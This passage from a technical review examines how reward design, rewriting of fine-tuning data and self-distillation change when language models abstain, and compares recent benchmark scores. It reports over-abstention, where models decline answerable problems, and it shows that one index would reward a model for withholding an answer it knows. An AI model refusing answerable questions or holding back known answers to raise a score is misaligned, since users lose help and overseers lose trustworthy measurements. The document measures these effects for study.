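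The reward also encourages some abstention on hard but answerable problems. Suppose a share s of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Abstaining earns s points on average, while answering earns (1 − s)p, where p is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Abstaining is better when

p < s/(1 − s)

This threshold is 0.11 when s is 10%, 0.43 when it is 30%, and 1 when it is 50%. A model that can partly recognise unanswerable problems will abstain less on answerable ones than the threshold implies, but the trend fits the results. When s was 50%, average accuracy on answerable maths problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The losses on AMC 2023, a hard competition, may have the same cause, although that test has only 40 problems.

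### Rewriting a few fine-tuning examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* examines which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set affect abstention, and how best to change them. It scores each example with an influence function, which estimates how much giving that example slightly more weight would raise the probability of 300 abstaining replies. One high-scoring example contains a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and a reply that declines. In a low-scoring one, the question is whether two musical works are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them confidently.

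The experiments then changed the 2.5% of examples at the top or bottom of this ranking and retrained each of four small models from the start. Because the examples in each group were changed together, the results don't show the effect of any single example. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing the replies with abstentions raised abstention in all four models. For three of the models, the table gives the result for whichever group, top or bottom, did better. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

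| Model | Correct abstention: original | Random examples rewritten | Selected examples rewritten | Precision: original | Selected examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 35% | 39% | 49% | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 63% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The ranking clearly finds better examples to rewrite than random choice does. The paper describes the resulting over-abstention as limited, but the figures suggest it is substantial. If we treat the averages as totals, Qwen gained about 16 correct abstentions and about 20 wrong ones for every 100 unanswerable questions. The other two models gained roughly 80 to 90 wrong abstentions for every 100 additional correct ones.

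Rewriting top-ranked examples often raised abstention a lot early in training, but the increase gradually faded as training continued. The effect of rewriting bottom-ranked examples could appear more slowly and keep growing.

### Training on one problem

*AbstentionOPSD* starts from the observation that reasoning models often identify a missing detail in a question but answer it anyway. Qwen3 4B's reasoning identified the problem in nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 43% of those.

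The method trains the model on a single problem, about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the initial rate is missing. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with two extra sentences in its prompt, telling it to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain otherwise. The student writes replies without those sentences. At each token, training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's:

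loss = average over tokens of Σ P(v) log[P(v)/Q(v)]

P(v) is the probability that the student gives to the next token v, and Q(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to it. The run has ten updates, each using 32 replies, and needs no answers or labels.

| Model | Method | Abstained on unanswerable | Right on answerable | Abstained on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | No training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
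| | Prompt only | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| | 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| | One problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | No training | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0% |
| | Prompt only | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0% |
| | One problem | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

After training, the 4B model overrode its own diagnosis in only 4.5% of cases. Restoring the missing sentence to the payphone problem eliminated the gain, so the gain depends on the missing information and not just on ten more updates.

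The comparison with 1,120 problems overstates the benefit of training on a single example, because many of those problems were answerable and the student and teacher already agreed on them. Training on only the 672 unanswerable problems gave almost the same overall accuracy as training on one (86.0% against 86.6%). The choice of problem also matters, since two candidates on which the student and teacher barely differed gave no real improvement.

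Too many updates can also make results worse. The 1.7B model did best after four updates and had become less accurate by the tenth. Training the larger models for longer gradually increased abstention on hard science questions.

The method can only train a model to reproduce, without the prompt, behavior that the prompt already produces. This works for questions with missing premises, because the model can find the problem by reading the question. It is less promising for questions about an obscure person's birthday, because a prompt can't give the teacher a reliable signal of whether it knows the date. Ten updates changed abstention a great deal, so a short run of ordinary training might undo the change just as quickly, but the study did not test this.

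### What developers have disclosed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training in unusual detail. Llama 3 wrote factual questions about passages from its own pretraining data and answered each one several times. It then graded the answers against the passage for correctness and for how informative they were. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which Meta used as a training example.

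Because the knowledge check uses the passage as a reference, it can catch errors that the model repeats every time, which labels based on disagreement miss. In AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 44% of unanswerable questions before post-training and 66% afterwards. Post-training had many other parts, so the rise can't be attributed to the knowledge check alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes giving the model tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting this. A month later, OpenAI published the SimpleQA figures discussed at the start, in which abstention rose from 1% in one small model to 52% in another. Those figures do not show whether a particular kind of training caused the change.

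### Scores for current models

The scores available for newer models are also evidence about behaviour only. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident. The main score, out of 100 questions, is

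score = right − wrong

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. This scoring is the threshold rule with a penalty of 1, although the prompt doesn't include the penalty. When the test was released, a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is different from the error rate defined earlier:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

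The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one therefore has a rate of 100%, while a program that always abstains has a rate of 0%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the first version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the Fable 5 and 5.1 results in September, using the first version. In the next table, most of the wrong-answer shares and the scores at a penalty of 3 are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the newer version uses the same formulas.

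| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 |

Most of the progress since 2025 comes from models knowing more. When Fable 5 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, a higher share than Opus 4.1. Fable 5.1 then gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions than Fable 5, so its score stayed level. Claude Opus 5 also became more likely to answer when unsure, and The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate had risen to 50%.

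Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the newer version. It is also the only model in the table that would outscore a model that always abstains at a penalty of 3, but it would not do so at a penalty of 9.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the newer version of the benchmark, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The Gemini models rank below the three leading Fable 5.2 settings, the lowest of which scores 64, so they answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. But if they got more than about 49% right, they would beat Fable 5.2 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. The best model to deploy may therefore depend on the penalty.

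Rankings of general ability have begun to give abstention some credit, though not always sensibly. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Suppose the index applies those weights directly to a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions. Replacing one abstention with a right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy. It also raises the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right, from 57% (12 of 21) to 60% (12 of 20). That subtracts 0.14 points, so the model would score slightly higher by withholding an answer it knows.

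A deployed product can also use more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of tasks in the general index, including some from AA-Omniscience, to Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the abstentions and errors in Fable 5's score may therefore come from Opus 4.8.

### When to add abstention data and when to test again

Abstention examples belong in every later stage of training, because each stage can change the behaviour:

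- Fine-tuning on reasoning. The worked solutions should include some that find a problem unanswerable and end by saying so. A set in which every solution reaches an answer is the likeliest cause of the 24-point fall.
- Reinforcement learning. About 10% unanswerable problems is a reasonable starting share. These teach the model to spot faulty questions, so the developer also needs a reward for abstaining on questions it doesn't know.
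- After the last stage. If the model abstains well with a prompt but not without one, a short run of self-distillation is a cheap repair for missing premises.

If a model starts abstaining less during ordinary fine-tuning, the developer should look for confident replies to unanswerable questions in the training data and rewrite them, because deleting such examples did not reliably help.

The developer should test abstention before and after each training stage, and again after changing the system prompt, the reasoning budget or the rules for passing questions to another model. The tests should use one fixed set of answerable and unanswerable questions, so that results are comparable, and a second set of factual questions, relabeled as known or unknown to the current model. For both sets, the developer should report over-abstention alongside correct abstention.

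Small losses in abstention are easy to miss. If a model abstains on about 60% of unanswerable questions, two independent tests of 500 questions each can reliably detect a change of about 6 points. Detecting a 2-point loss like the one in Tülu 3 8B would take about 4,600 questions per test, or fewer if both tests use the same questions. Small losses can also add up across stages, so the developer should compare the final model with the version that first learned to abstain as well as with the previous stage.
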